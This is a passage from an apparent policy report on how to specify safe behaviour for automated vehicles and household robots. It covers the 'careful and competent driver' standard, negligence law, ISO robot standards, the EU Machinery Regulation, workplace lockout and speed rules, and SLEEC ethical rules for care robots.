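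Regulators in Britain and the Netherlands have begun to make the phrase "careful and competent driver" testable. Britain's driving test agency and its vehicle approval agency have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of behavioral competencies for automated vehicles, intended first for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as one who drives well enough to enter the training program for driving examiners, which at least identifies some real people to compare the system with.

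The Department for Transport reasons, questionably, that automated vehicles as a whole will be as safe as careful and competent drivers if each vehicle behaves like one. A person who handles a junction carefully will almost certainly also recognize a bus, but a learned system can pass the same junction test and then fail to recognize the back half of a bus. An examiner used to human candidates might never think to test for that mistake. In the department's summary of responses to the call for evidence (2026), some respondents raised the related concern that automated vehicles may vary less than human drivers, so an error in one could be an error in all of them.

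The consultation closed on September 9, 2026. The next day the transport technology association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), which supported the draft but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. Members of Parliament debated driverless vehicles on November 25. Salisbury (2026) reported in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* that the motor trade's professional institute objected that the draft sets no competence requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. The principles were still a draft, and the responsible minister, Lightwood (2026), told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the final version would come before it in 2027. Ministers may also consult the principles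 when deciding whether to investigate an incident or penalize a company.

### Which careful human a robot should resemble

The careful human is an attractive standard for household robots because it covers situations that no public text covers. In the living room from the start of this report, a careful cleaner would move the blanket away from the space heater, stack the papers without sorting them, and leave the charger where its owner would see it. If the half-full glass looked like an unfinished drink, the cleaner would leave it or ask. A visitor who hadn't read the robot's manual would expect roughly the same behavior from it.

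However, the answer depends on which human the robot is supposed to resemble. Suppose a woman asks the robot to help her elderly father out of bed. Careful people might respond to this request differently. A trained care worker would check whether he can bear his own weight, and might fetch a hoist or a second person. The daughter, without training, might pull him up by the arms, which care workers learn to avoid because it can injure a shoulder. A guest would probably find someone else to help.

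English negligence law partly addresses this problem by fitting the standard to the task. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a householder had fitted a door handle himself, and a visitor fell when it came off in use. The court held the householder to the standard of a reasonably competent carpenter doing a small job of that kind, not that of a professional working under contract, and he won. By analogy, a robot that lifts people should match somebody competent at lifting people, even if it spends most of its day dusting. A single robot might then have to match a cleaner, a care worker and a cook on the same day. A manufacturer that can't make the safety case for lifting could exclude it from the robot's declared uses, though the owner might still ask the robot to lift someone.

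Written standards already exist for some of these people. British nurses' professional code requires them to recognize the limits of their competence and ask for help. New care workers in England train toward the Care Certificate, whose topics include moving people safely, privacy and dignity. US workplace rules require forklift operators to pass an evaluation of their driving and repeat it at least every three years. Domestic cleaners usually need no license, and guests have only etiquette to follow. Workplaces also have their own procedures, which a later section covers.

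These codes would help a developer find hazards, but they omit a lot. The nurses' code requires nurses to "treat people as individuals and uphold their dignity", which is at least as hard to program as a safe following distance. Training courses also assume that trainees already know that hot water burns and that old people can be unsteady. An employer could therefore learn less from a robot's certificate than from a person's. Driving tests have the same limitation because they also assume knowledge that people already have.

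The comparison works worst where robots and people differ physically. A person who feels faint while carrying a pan can usually put it down, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall. A robot can stand motionless in a dark hallway all night, and no code for care workers covers this because care workers don't do it. Human conduct also provides little guidance about battery fires, or about a software update that changes how the robot grips a cup.

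The draft vehicle principles could be adapted to robots quite easily, apart from the first. A robot should keep control of its movements, anticipate hazards, behave predictably, take particular care around vulnerable people and stay within its design limits. But the department left passenger safety and wellbeing, such as checking seat belts, to other parts of the regulatory system. The main safety concern with a care robot is the person in its arms, so principles for care robots would have to start with that person's safety and wellbeing.

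### Negligence and product liability

The reasonable person in negligence law is a broader version of the careful driver. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack near his neighbor's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the cottages burned. He argued that he had used his own best judgment, but the court held him to the standard of a prudent person. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, experienced one.

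Both decisions are useful for thinking about robots. A court can compare conduct with the standard without knowing the defendant's reasoning, and by analogy a robot would get no allowance for being new to the job. But a robot cannot be a defendant. It has no legal duties or money, and the prospect of paying damages does not make it more careful. A court instead asks whether the manufacturer took reasonable care in designing the robot, the owner in using it, and any remote operator in supervising it.

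Aircraft autopilots are the oldest precedent. US courts have mostly held airlines responsible for accidents involving autopilots, in part because pilots have a duty to monitor and override them. An owner who is asleep upstairs while a robot empties the dishwasher can't monitor or override it, so it would be unfair to hold the owner responsible on the same grounds.

Product liability concerns the product itself, so the injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. In Britain, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The EU has a similar test. Its new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. In the United States, courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

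These tests again raise the question of what counts as correct behavior. People have decades of experience with cars and broadly agree on what to expect of them, but hardly anyone has lived with a household robot. A court might well compare the robot's behavior with that of a careful human. The law professor Ryan Abbott made a similar proposal in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), arguing that when a computer takes over a person's task and is safer than a reasonable person would be, courts should judge its acts under negligence principles instead of asking whether its design was defective.

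Some injuries might still not be covered by either kind of claim. Suppose a robot carrying laundry steps on a loose stair, falls and hurts a child. The owner did not know the stair was loose, and a court may not treat failure to anticipate every loose stair as a design defect. The family then bears the loss, and the manufacturer has less financial reason to improve how its robots test their footing.

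### Safety as a set of constraints

An open standard of conduct fits more easily into Koopman and Widen's constraint-based definition of safety, introduced in the first section, than into one based only on risk, where it has no obvious place. They define a safety constraint as a limit that stakeholders impose on risk or on other aspects of the system, so a constraint could also restrict how harm falls on different groups.

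They also count harm to society, such as a blocked fire engine, as a loss, and they consider patterns of losses as well as single events. They define a safety case without the usual restriction to a given operating environment, because an autonomous system has to respond acceptably when it is outside that environment.

Koopman and Widen imagine automated driving that halves total road deaths but doubles deaths among pedestrians. Similarly, suppose care robots halve the total number of falls in nursing homes, but residents with dementia fall twice as often because the robots startle them. The robots succeed if judged only on total risk, but they fail under the revised definition if it includes a constraint against a large increase in risk for residents with dementia. A careful nurse would also stop approaching those residents in a way that made them fall, even if falls had decreased overall.

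The definition does not supply the constraints, many of which legislatures and courts have already written for cars. For a household robot, somebody has to decide who the stakeholders are, and the manufacturer has more reason to listen to the owner who pays than to a visitor, a neighbor or a cleaner. Koopman and Widen warn that companies focused on compliance have a strong incentive to interpret definitions in whatever way makes compliance cheapest. A company that writes its own constraints has even more freedom to keep its compliance costs down.

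Koopman has since applied his approach beyond cars. In a conference talk reported in *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (James, 2026), he included household and humanoid robots, argued that liability matters, and said it is a misunderstanding to think that testing produces safety.

### Can an open standard give a test verdict?

A court applies the reasonable person standard after somebody has been hurt, when it knows what happened and has months to consider it, but a robot developer has to make thousands of such judgments beforehand. "Behave as a careful person would" gives no criterion for passing or failing a simulated episode. A few respondents raised a similar objection about cars with the Department for Transport, arguing that "careful and competent" is not an objective measure and means different things to different people. They added that case law provides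 no absolute standard for careless driving either.

Driving still manages with this standard because people have spent many decades developing guidance, examples and tests to support it. The Highway Code offers detailed guidance. Breaking one of its advisory rules is not in itself an offense, but either side in a court case can use the breach as evidence. Prosecutors have published examples of careless driving, such as driving too close to another vehicle. Driving examiners reach a verdict in under an hour. A British candidate fails for one serious or dangerous fault, or for more than 15 minor ones. Examiners use judgment, but they train together and work from the same fault categories.

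Legal practice can even produce numbers. Some respondents said courts consider 1.6 seconds a reasonable time for a human driver to perceive a danger and respond, and they wanted automated vehicles to be faster. In the previous section's example of two cars at 30 m/s, replacing the 1-second reaction time with 1.6 seconds raises the minimum gap from 48.75 to 66.75 meters. An automated car may react faster than a human, so its developer need not adopt the human figure, but an outsider could compare the developer's choice with it.

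This is a good reply to the claim that open standards can never be tested, but it is less reassuring for household robots. Driving is a single activity that takes place largely in public. Police attend serious crashes, insurers process claims, and courts see similar collisions again and again. Household accidents mostly happen in private, and relatives seldom sue each other over them. Household tasks also vary so much that guidance on carrying hot soup would help little with moving a sleeping baby's blanket. The standard will probably become testable first in jobs that already have trainers and examiners, such as forklift driving and some kinds of care.

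A developer could start building examples before any court cases exist. It could show experienced care workers from outside the company recordings of robots helping people out of bed, and ask each worker separately whether a careful colleague would have acted that way. If they nearly always agreed, their verdicts could serve as a test oracle, and the clear cases could become published examples. If they often disagreed, the developer would know that "careful" was too vague for that task. Experienced cleaners would probably agree on what to do about a blanket on a space heater. They might well disagree about whether to sort the owner's papers, and then only the owner can decide.

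## What robot safety standards specify and what they leave open

Committees draft machine safety standards, so no single company can adjust one to suit its product. Most robot standards build on ISO 12100, a general standard for assessing the risks of machines. Under ISO 12100, the manufacturer first decides what the machine is for.

### Intended use and the limits of a machine

Under ISO 12100, a manufacturer works through five steps:

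1. It sets the limits of the machine, including its tasks, its users, the space it needs and how long its parts will last.
2. It identifies the hazards at every stage from installation to scrapping.
3. It estimates the risk of each hazard from the severity and probability of the harm.
4. It decides which risks are too high.
5. It reduces those risks, by changing the design where possible, then by adding guards or other protective devices, and only then by warning the user.

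The manufacturer repeats the cycle until the remaining risk is acceptable.

The first step is to define the "intended use". The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), part of the proposal for the EU's new machinery law, define this as use "in accordance with the information provided in the instructions for use". The manufacturer writes those instructions, so it largely decides what counts as intended use. But it must also allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", where predictable human behavior leads people to go against the instructions, such as by standing on a chair to change a light bulb.

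Suppose a factory buys a robot arm that stacks cartons on pallets. The limits on its use fit on half a page: cartons of up to 20 kg, two stacking patterns, trained operators and a fenced area. The hazards are easy to list. The arm could crush someone against the fence or drop a carton, a stack could topple, and the arm could start moving while a technician clears a jam. Engineers can place the fence far enough away that the arm cannot trap anyone against it, and fit a switch that stops the arm when someone opens the gate. They can foresee that a worker in a hurry will try to climb in to straighten a carton, so they make the fence hard to climb. They end up with a finite list of hazards and a measure against each. They can test these measures, for example by opening the gate and timing how long the arm takes to stop.

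Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a home robot that accepts any spoken request. Rachman and colleagues open their essay with an example set in a care home in 2036: "Run me a bath—nice and toasty." The manufacturer can specify the robot's weight, reach and battery life, but it can describe the robot's tasks as little more than "household tasks at the user's request". The users may include a four-year-old, a guest and a person with dementia.

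An engineer can quickly identify scalding, drowning and flooding as the main hazards of a bath. British safety guidance for care homes even sets a maximum water temperature of 44 °C for vulnerable residents. But the engineer would have to repeat the analysis for pills, candles, stepladders and everything else that someone might ask the robot to handle, and then for combinations of them. Estimating the risks would also require data that nobody has on how often each kind of user makes each request and what state the house is in at the time.

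Excluding baths in the manual would not stop people from asking the robot for one. The robot could refuse, unlike most machines, but it would have to recognize that "leave the hot tap on for ten minutes" may be a request for a bath.

The method is therefore hard to apply from the first step, on which every later step depends. It still works for hazards of the robot's body, such as battery fires and pinched fingers, which engineers can list without knowing what anyone will ask the robot to do. A manufacturer could also declare a short list of chores and assess each one. That seems a sensible way to launch a product, though it loses much of the appeal of a general-purpose robot.

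### Limits on force and distance

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers robots and Part 2 covers their integration, as Robotics 24/7's *Robot Safety Experts Outline Updates to Key Industrial Safety Standards* explains. An arm that is harmless with a foam gripper can be lethal with a knife, so the integrator, usually the company that installs the robot, assesses the whole application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the surroundings. The 2025 edition therefore applies the term "collaborative" to applications and no longer to robots.

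For applications in which robots and people may touch, Part 2 now incorporates material from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that ISO published in 2016. Under that specification, a robot that traps a person's hand may press on it with at most 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kg. The limit for the face is 65 newtons. The accompanying pressure limits draw on pain thresholds that researchers measured in 100 healthy adults, so they are a doubtful guide for a frail resident or a child. ISO has a working group on biomechanical data for contact between people and robots.

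Other applications keep people and moving robots apart. The robot must stop before a person can reach it, which requires a minimum distance of roughly

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + c

where v_h is the speed of the approaching person, v_r is the speed of the robot toward them, t_r is the system's reaction time, t_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, b is its braking distance, and c is an allowance for the person's reach and for measurement errors. Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then stops in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 meters, with an allowance of 0.25 meters. The usual assumption for a walking adult is 1.6 m/s, so the minimum distance is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 1.14 meters.

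This calculation resembles the one for following distance between cars, but the standards supply both the formula and the walking speed, so two engineers with the same robot should get similar answers. But the assumed speed may not suit a home. If a child runs toward the robot at 3 m/s, the minimum distance rises to 1.70 meters.

ISO 10218 excludes consumer products, so a household robot needs another standard. The closest is ISO 13482, whose current edition (ISO, 2014) covers personal care robots used as intended or under reasonably foreseeable conditions. By June 2026, a final draft of its revision was in the approval phase.

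An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), devotes about eight pages to robot motion, including collisions and falls, and about one to "Autonomous decisions and actions". It requires manufacturers to consider whether standard data on how fast people approach a machine suit the robot's users, "especially for elderly people and children". Page counts are a crude measure of emphasis, but Sárosi's review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), also found that most concentrated on physical safety.

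### Judgments about the task

A consumer brochure from BSI, the British standards body, lists "incorrect robotic autonomous decisions and actions" among the hazards that manufacturers should assess under ISO 13482. The 2014 edition of the standard requires manufacturers to design the robot so that a wrong decision does not cause an unacceptable risk of harm, but it gives no general account of which decisions are wrong. According to the brochure, the standard does not cover ethical issues.

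Several definitions in the 2024 draft leave similar gaps. A "hazardous speed" is one that "creates an unacceptable risk", and "allowed contact" is any contact "permitted by the manufacturer". Under the second definition, a robot that takes an old woman's arm to steady her is making allowed contact if its manufacturer permits it, even if she doesn't want the help.

The manufacturer has similar discretion over testing. ISO has published test methods to accompany ISO 13482, but the manufacturer "determines the required tests and appropriate testing parameters" from its own risk assessment. If the manufacturer overlooks a hazard in that assessment, it may never test for that hazard.

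The request for a bath shows where the texts stop:

| Question | Where the manufacturer can find an answer |
|---|---|
| How hot may the robot's casing get? | ISO 13732-1 on hot surfaces, which the draft ISO 13482 references |
| How hard may the robot's arm press on a trapped hand? | ISO/TS 15066, though its limits are for industrial work |
| How hot may the bath water be? | Its own risk assessment, perhaps with guidance for care homes |
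| May the robot answer the door while the tap is running? | Its own risk assessment |
| May the robot run a bath for a four-year-old who asks? | Its own risk assessment |

The answers in the first two rows apply whatever the robot is doing, but the others depend on what a bath involves and who is getting into it.

Newer standards projects mostly add requirements for the robot's body. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1) addresses robots that need active control to stay balanced and may fall if they lose power. It was a committee draft in June 2026. It applies only to workplaces "where the public is excluded or restricted from access", so it would cover a humanoid in a closed warehouse but not the same model in a living room. For other settings, it refers manufacturers to standards such as ISO 13482.

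A standard specifically for household robots, IEC 63682, is also being developed. The British draft, BSI's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), went out for comment on January 23. Its subtitle, "Particular requirements", follows the naming pattern of the IEC's household appliance standards, which deal mainly with dangers such as electric shock, overheating and moving parts. Those standards offer good rules for a robot's charger, but they were not designed to cover decisions such as what a robot should do with somebody's medicine.

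ISO is also preparing requirements common to industrial and service robots. *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2026), which was a working draft in April, recognizes that people of "any age or ability" may use service robots, but its scope excludes lifting or transporting people. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 also has no requirements for transporting people. A manufacturer whose robot carries an elderly man from his bed to a chair would need other standards, perhaps those for medical devices.

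### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are often voluntary, but they can have legal effect. In the EU, a machine that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Those requirements will come from the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces an older directive on January 20, 2027.

Article 8 of the regulation (EUR-Lex version) requires machinery to meet essential safety requirements when people use it "for their intended use or under conditions which can reasonably be foreseen". This puts the method of ISO 12100 into law. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) identifies robot autonomy and "self-evolving behaviour" as important additions to the law. For machines with such behaviour, Annex III requires control systems that do not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement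 space.

That requirement is clear for the palletizing robot. For a home robot, its effect depends on how the manufacturer defines the task. If the manual lists thirty chores, the robot must not do any others, and an inspector can test whether it refuses. If the manual refers to "household tasks", the requirement excludes very little. Lawyers could also argue about whether a model that stops learning before sale is "self-evolving".

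The regulation may not apply to every household robot, because it excludes household appliances covered by the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment laws, which have their own safety requirements. A robot vacuum cleaner is clearly an appliance, but a humanoid that cooks and helps people to bed may not be.

Where the regulation does apply, authorities have some ways to check a manufacturer's judgment. They can request the source code or programming logic if they need it to assess compliance, although a learned model's code reveals little about what the robot will do with a hot pan. The Commission can also add categories to the list of machinery that requires outside assessment. For machines that present a serious inherent risk, one ground for adding them is uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of new technology. General-purpose home robots are plausible candidates.

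More detailed EU requirements for AI in machinery are not due until 2028. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, most of the EU AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. This change was long contested, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardization. The Commission must now write requirements equivalent to the Act's into the Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by the French occupational safety organization EUROGIP. Home robots may reach European customers before then.

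### The case for leaving tasks to the manufacturer

There is a good reason for this division of labor. In the introduction to the 2024 draft, ISO says that hazards often have sources unique to a particular robot system, and that the same hazard can carry different risks in different robots. A manufacturer may therefore depart from the listed protective measures if a risk assessment supports the alternative. A strict rule for every robot could prohibit a safe design or require a useless guard. Manufacturers also know their machines better than a committee does, and committees are slow. The revision of ISO 13482 came twelve years after the first edition.

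This argument is convincing for robots that do one job. Their risks vary by model and site, but someone can assess each combination before work begins. The risks of a general-purpose robot also vary with each request. In a factory, the integrator would assess a new application, but a home has no integrator. The manufacturer cannot assess a particular request, such as one for a bath, before it is made, and the owner is not trained to assess it. That leaves the robot, which would have to assess the risk just before acting. Its manufacturer would then need evidence that the robot assesses risk well, and so would again need a standard for judging the robot's decisions.

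### Attempts to fill the gap

In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticizes the revision of ISO 13482. Lee argues that safety depends on how the person and the robot affect each other. For example, a man with a walking frame might reach for a robot to steady himself. If the robot backs away to keep its distance, it avoids a collision, but he falls.

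Lee acknowledges that the standard includes hazards such as unpredictability and incorrect decisions, but objects that it has no binding criteria or test methods for the hazards that arise from this relationship. Lee also does not accept a narrower operating envelope as the solution, because children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal conditions in a home. Someone must also decide whose way of walking sets the baseline and how much risk is acceptable. Lee considers these value judgments and points out that older adults, often the main intended users, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard.

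The point about representation is persuasive, and a committee could act on it immediately. Writing the missing criteria is harder. In the interview, Lee proposes that engineers ask whether the robot engages safely with people whatever state they are in. That is a better question than whether the robot's outputs stay within limits, but a tester would still need to know what the robot should do when the man reaches for it.

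Other groups are planning standards specifically for humanoids. The IEEE Humanoid Study Group's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) proposed work on classification, stability and interaction with people. In August 2026, China's industry ministry proposed at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). They would cover areas including capability tests, application scenarios, safety governance and ethics. Grading capabilities would help buyers compare robots, but a high grade for carrying trays would not settle whether a robot should carry hot soup past a crawling baby.

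China has moved closer to rules of conduct since then. On November 30 the science ministry issued ethical guidelines for robot research and development. *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that they call for mechanisms that let people suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operations. Two days later the industry ministry announced a consultation, open from December 3 to 9, on a plan for a mandatory national standard on humanoid ethics. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that the standard would require robots to keep reminding people that they are robots and to get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact, and would prohibit them from encouraging emotional dependence.

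These requirements have several of the advantages of traffic rules. They would apply whatever the task, and a visitor could learn to expect them. An inspector could easily check whether a robot asks before it touches someone. A government would impose them, though *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard. Eight companion standards would cover topics such as mechanical safety, chargers and data recording.

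But even the rule on contact would need interpretation in a bathroom. A resident with severe dementia may be unable to give meaningful confirmation before a robot washes her. If she slips under the water, the robot should not wait for confirmation before helping her.

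## Site rules and house rules as a specification

Warehouses come closer to having a traffic code than any other place where robots might work. Before a robot arrives, a warehouse already has rules for everything that moves around in it. Painted lines separate people from forklifts, signs give speed limits, and staff need permission for dangerous jobs. The employer writes most of these rules, so they don't depend on the robot's manufacturer.

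### Workplace rules and whom they bind

Public law often requires a site to have a rule and leaves the content to the employer. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, says in its forklift regulation that "all traffic regulations shall be observed, including authorized plant speed limits". OSHA doesn't set the speed limit, but it does require drivers to stay about three truck lengths behind the truck ahead, and to slow down and sound the horn where their view is blocked. British employers must organize a workplace so that pedestrians and vehicles can move around safely, and must mark traffic routes where safety requires it.

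In the United States, signs at the entrance to a room with exposed live electrical parts must forbid unqualified people to enter. People qualify through training. A robot is neither a qualified nor an unqualified person, so the employer has to decide whether it may go in.

The most detailed rules concern machines under repair. A worker who reaches into a conveyor to clear a jam can lose a hand if a colleague switches it back on. Under OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, regulation 1910.147, the worker shuts the machine down, disconnects it from its energy sources and puts a lock on the switch or valve. The worker then releases any stored energy, such as pressure in a hose, and checks that the machine is de-energized. Normally only the employee who applied a lock may remove it, according to the workplace safety magazine ISHN.

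The employer writes the procedure, supplies the locks and trains the staff. At least once a year, an authorized employee who does not use the procedure inspects it to correct "any deviations or inadequacies". The inspector therefore checks both conformance to the procedure and the adequacy of the procedure itself.

OSHA wrote the regulation for human employees. Employers must teach staff who only work near a locked machine not to restart it, and they would have to turn that prohibition into a requirement for the robot. A lock works even if the robot doesn't recognize it. In some cases the employer may instead use a warning tag, which doesn't physically restrain the machine, so the robot would have to recognize the tag and interpret it correctly.

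An exemption for machines with a plug is more awkward. It applies if unplugging the machine controls the hazard and the person doing the repair has exclusive control of the plug. A robot that tidies cables might plug the machine back in, so an employer with such a robot in the room can no longer assume that control is exclusive. The regulation also doesn't count push buttons as energy-isolating devices, so a technician repairing the robot itself can't rely on its stop button or on telling it to keep still.

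Permits to work cover dangerous jobs that are not routine. In the United States, before an employee enters certain tanks and other confined spaces, a supervisor signs a permit that lists the space, the purpose of the entry, the people who may enter, the hazards and the measures to control them. A robot that could read the permit would have a more exact specification than most homeowners could give it, but the specification would apply only to that space and would expire no later than the end of the job.

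ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the current edition of ISO 3691-4, includes requirements for preparing the zones where driverless trucks operate. *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a guide to the previous edition by the testing company TÜV Rheinland, gives the example of a truck with more than half a meter of clearance on both sides and ahead. If its system for detecting people is active, the truck may drive at its rated speed in an "operating zone". If the detection is muted, the limit falls to 0.3 m/s, and the area becomes an "operating hazard zone" with floor markings or extra warnings.

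An engineer can program these limits, an inspector can measure them, and a person walking through can see the markings. The standard requires a truck to stop before it touches a stationary person, but according to TÜV Rheinland, it does not cover people who walk toward the truck or step sideways into its path. An ISO draft also sets no requirements for the additional hazards of trucks in public zones or nuclear environments.

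| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Who checks it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes and speed limits | Employer, under a general legal duty | Supervisors and government inspectors | Drivers and pedestrians on the site |
| Restricted areas | Employer, partly under safety law | Supervisors and government inspectors | Anyone without the required training or permission |
| Lockout | Employer, following OSHA's minimum requirements | A second authorized employee each year, and OSHA inspectors | Employees who repair, use or work near the machine |
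| Permit to work | Employer, with a new permit for each job | The supervisor who signs it, and government inspectors | The people named on it |
| Zones for driverless trucks | ISO sets requirements, and the site applies them | Whoever approves the installation | The manufacturer and the site operator |

If a robot breaks one of these rules, an inspector would hold the employer responsible, so the employer has a reason to ask the manufacturer for evidence that the robot can follow the site's rules.

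### Turning a speed limit into a requirement

Suppose a hospital adopts the rule "Robots must travel at no more than 1.5 m/s within 3 m of a person." A robot is moving at 2 m/s along a corridor and can brake at 1 m/s². A nurse is walking toward it at 1.6 m/s, and the robot's estimate of the distance may be wrong by 0.4 m. (All these values are illustrative.)

The robot needs half a second to slow from 2 to 1.5 m/s. In that time it travels 0.875 m and the nurse walks 0.8 m. To obey the rule, it must therefore start slowing when its sensors put her at a distance of

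3 + 0.875 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 5.075 m

or about 5.1 m. A robot that reliably recognizes people only up to 4 m away can't follow the rule at this speed. The calculation also assumes that the robot reacts instantly. A delay of 0.3 seconds adds 1.08 m, because the two are approaching each other at 3.6 m/s, and the distance becomes about 6.2 m.

A second hospital might set a limit of 1 m/s within 2 m. Its rule covers a smaller area, but the robot has to slow down more, so it must start slowing earlier, at 5.5 m. A manufacturer that sells to both hospitals needs evidence for a range of limits and distances.

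The hospital's sentence also leaves the engineer to decide whether to measure distance from the robot's body or from the end of its outstretched arm, whether the limit applies to the arm's own speed, and whether a person behind a glass wall counts. The rule makes no allowance for someone who steps out of a doorway 2 m ahead, when the robot cannot slow down in time to comply. The engineer could treat this as an exception, as the safe-distance rule for cars does with cut-ins. Or the robot could slow down wherever a person might suddenly appear, which would make 1.5 m/s the limit throughout a corridor lined with doors.

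The rule would be inadequate even if the robot followed it perfectly, because it permits 1.5 m/s up to the moment of contact. Suppose the robot has slowed to 1.5 m/s and starts braking to a halt when the nurse is 3 m away. If she keeps walking, they collide after 1.2 seconds, while the robot is still moving at 0.3 m/s. Most nurses would step aside, but a patient with poor eyesight might not. The hospital needs another rule for short distances, which it could base on the separation formula from robot safety standards.

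### Writing rules where none exist

Traffic law has no rule for whether a care robot should open the curtains while a resident is undressed. A nurse would know what to do, but *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) points out that it is very difficult to turn what people find obviously reasonable into requirements for a machine.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for drawing such rules, known as SLEEC rules, from the people concerned. Ethicists, lawyers and people who know the setting choose general principles, such as privacy, and identify what the robot can do. They then draft a rule, look for conflicts between it and the robot's capabilities, and revise it until none remain.

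Each rule has the form "when this happens, do that, unless...", and may have several exceptions. In the standard example, a care-home robot opens the curtains when a resident asks. If she is undressed, it keeps them closed and explains why. But if she is also highly distressed, it opens them.

The last exception that applies takes priority, so the chosen order puts a resident's distress above her privacy. If the group swapped the two exceptions, the curtains would stay closed for a resident who was both undressed and highly distressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) reformulates the rule because reading "unless" as an inclusive "or", which is common in logic, leads to inconsistencies when there are several exceptions. The robot also needs a way to tell when distress is "high", and a camera that can detect whether someone is undressed is itself a threat to privacy.

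### A worked example with a care robot

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, apply the method to ALMI, a prototype robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Its developers chose its tasks with potential users and caregivers at an Alzheimer's center in Barcelona. The robot helps to cook pasta, and it can call for help in an emergency. In plain words, two of its rules are:

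- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case do not call for four minutes.

The two rules each seem sensible, but they can conflict. Suppose a man falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The first rule requires a call by the third minute after his fall, and the second forbids one until the fourth. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. Software can find such conflicts by translating the rules into logic and searching for situations in which the robot can't obey them all.

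Another check found that the rule about falls was too restrictive. It banned the call unless the man agreed, so the robot couldn't call if he was unconscious. The revised rule applies this ban only if he is responsive. The robot must now be able to tell whether he is, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and recognizing whether he answers.

Shortening the ban creates a problem that the software can't detect. The ban protected the man's right to refuse help, and now no rule stops the robot from calling against his wishes after one minute. Letting a smoke alarm override the ban would be better, because it would remove the conflict and the robot would still respect his refusal when there is no smoke. Calinescu and colleagues give the alarm this priority when they describe how the rules would work on the running robot.

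They also show how software can check a design against the rules. In a hypothetical design, the robot finishes fetching ingredients before it responds to a person's fall. The software finds a sequence of events in which the robot takes five minutes to call for help, though the rule allows only four.

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) tested a larger set of 233 rules for nine systems, including ALMI and a robot that helps people dress. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers had written the rules and reviewed them by hand. The software still found 20 conflicts and two cases in which the rules stopped a system from serving its purpose.

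It also found eight redundancies, where a rule adds nothing to the others. For example, a rule to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request is redundant if other rules already ensure that they open within 20. Redundancy causes problems only when someone changes one rule and forgets to update the others.

The most common problem was insufficiency, with 38 cases in which the rules allowed something the group wanted to prevent. ALMI's 39 rules had one such gap and three conflicts, and the group added four rules and deleted one to fix them. But someone has to write down each unwanted behavior before the software can check whether the rules prevent it. All the rule writers co-wrote the paper, and none took part as a patient or a care-home resident.

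It is easier to show that software follows the rules. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents nine rules for a robot that supervises exercise and meals for patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation center. The paper's software applies the rules while the robot runs. It chose the expected action in all 750 test cases and took 76 milliseconds on average, including communication with the robot.

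The tests are good evidence that the robot follows its nine rules, provided that it perceives its surroundings correctly. The test program supplied the conditions directly, so the robot did not have to work out whether a patient was tired or in pain. The expected actions came from the same rules, so the tests could not reveal a bad rule. Four academics who specialize in the SLEEC approach reviewed the rules, but none was a clinician.

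If a patient stops exercising too early, the robot first encourages her to continue. If that doesn't work, it asks how she is, and if the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's main program. A physiotherapist might still want the robot to ask about pain before encouraging her to continue.

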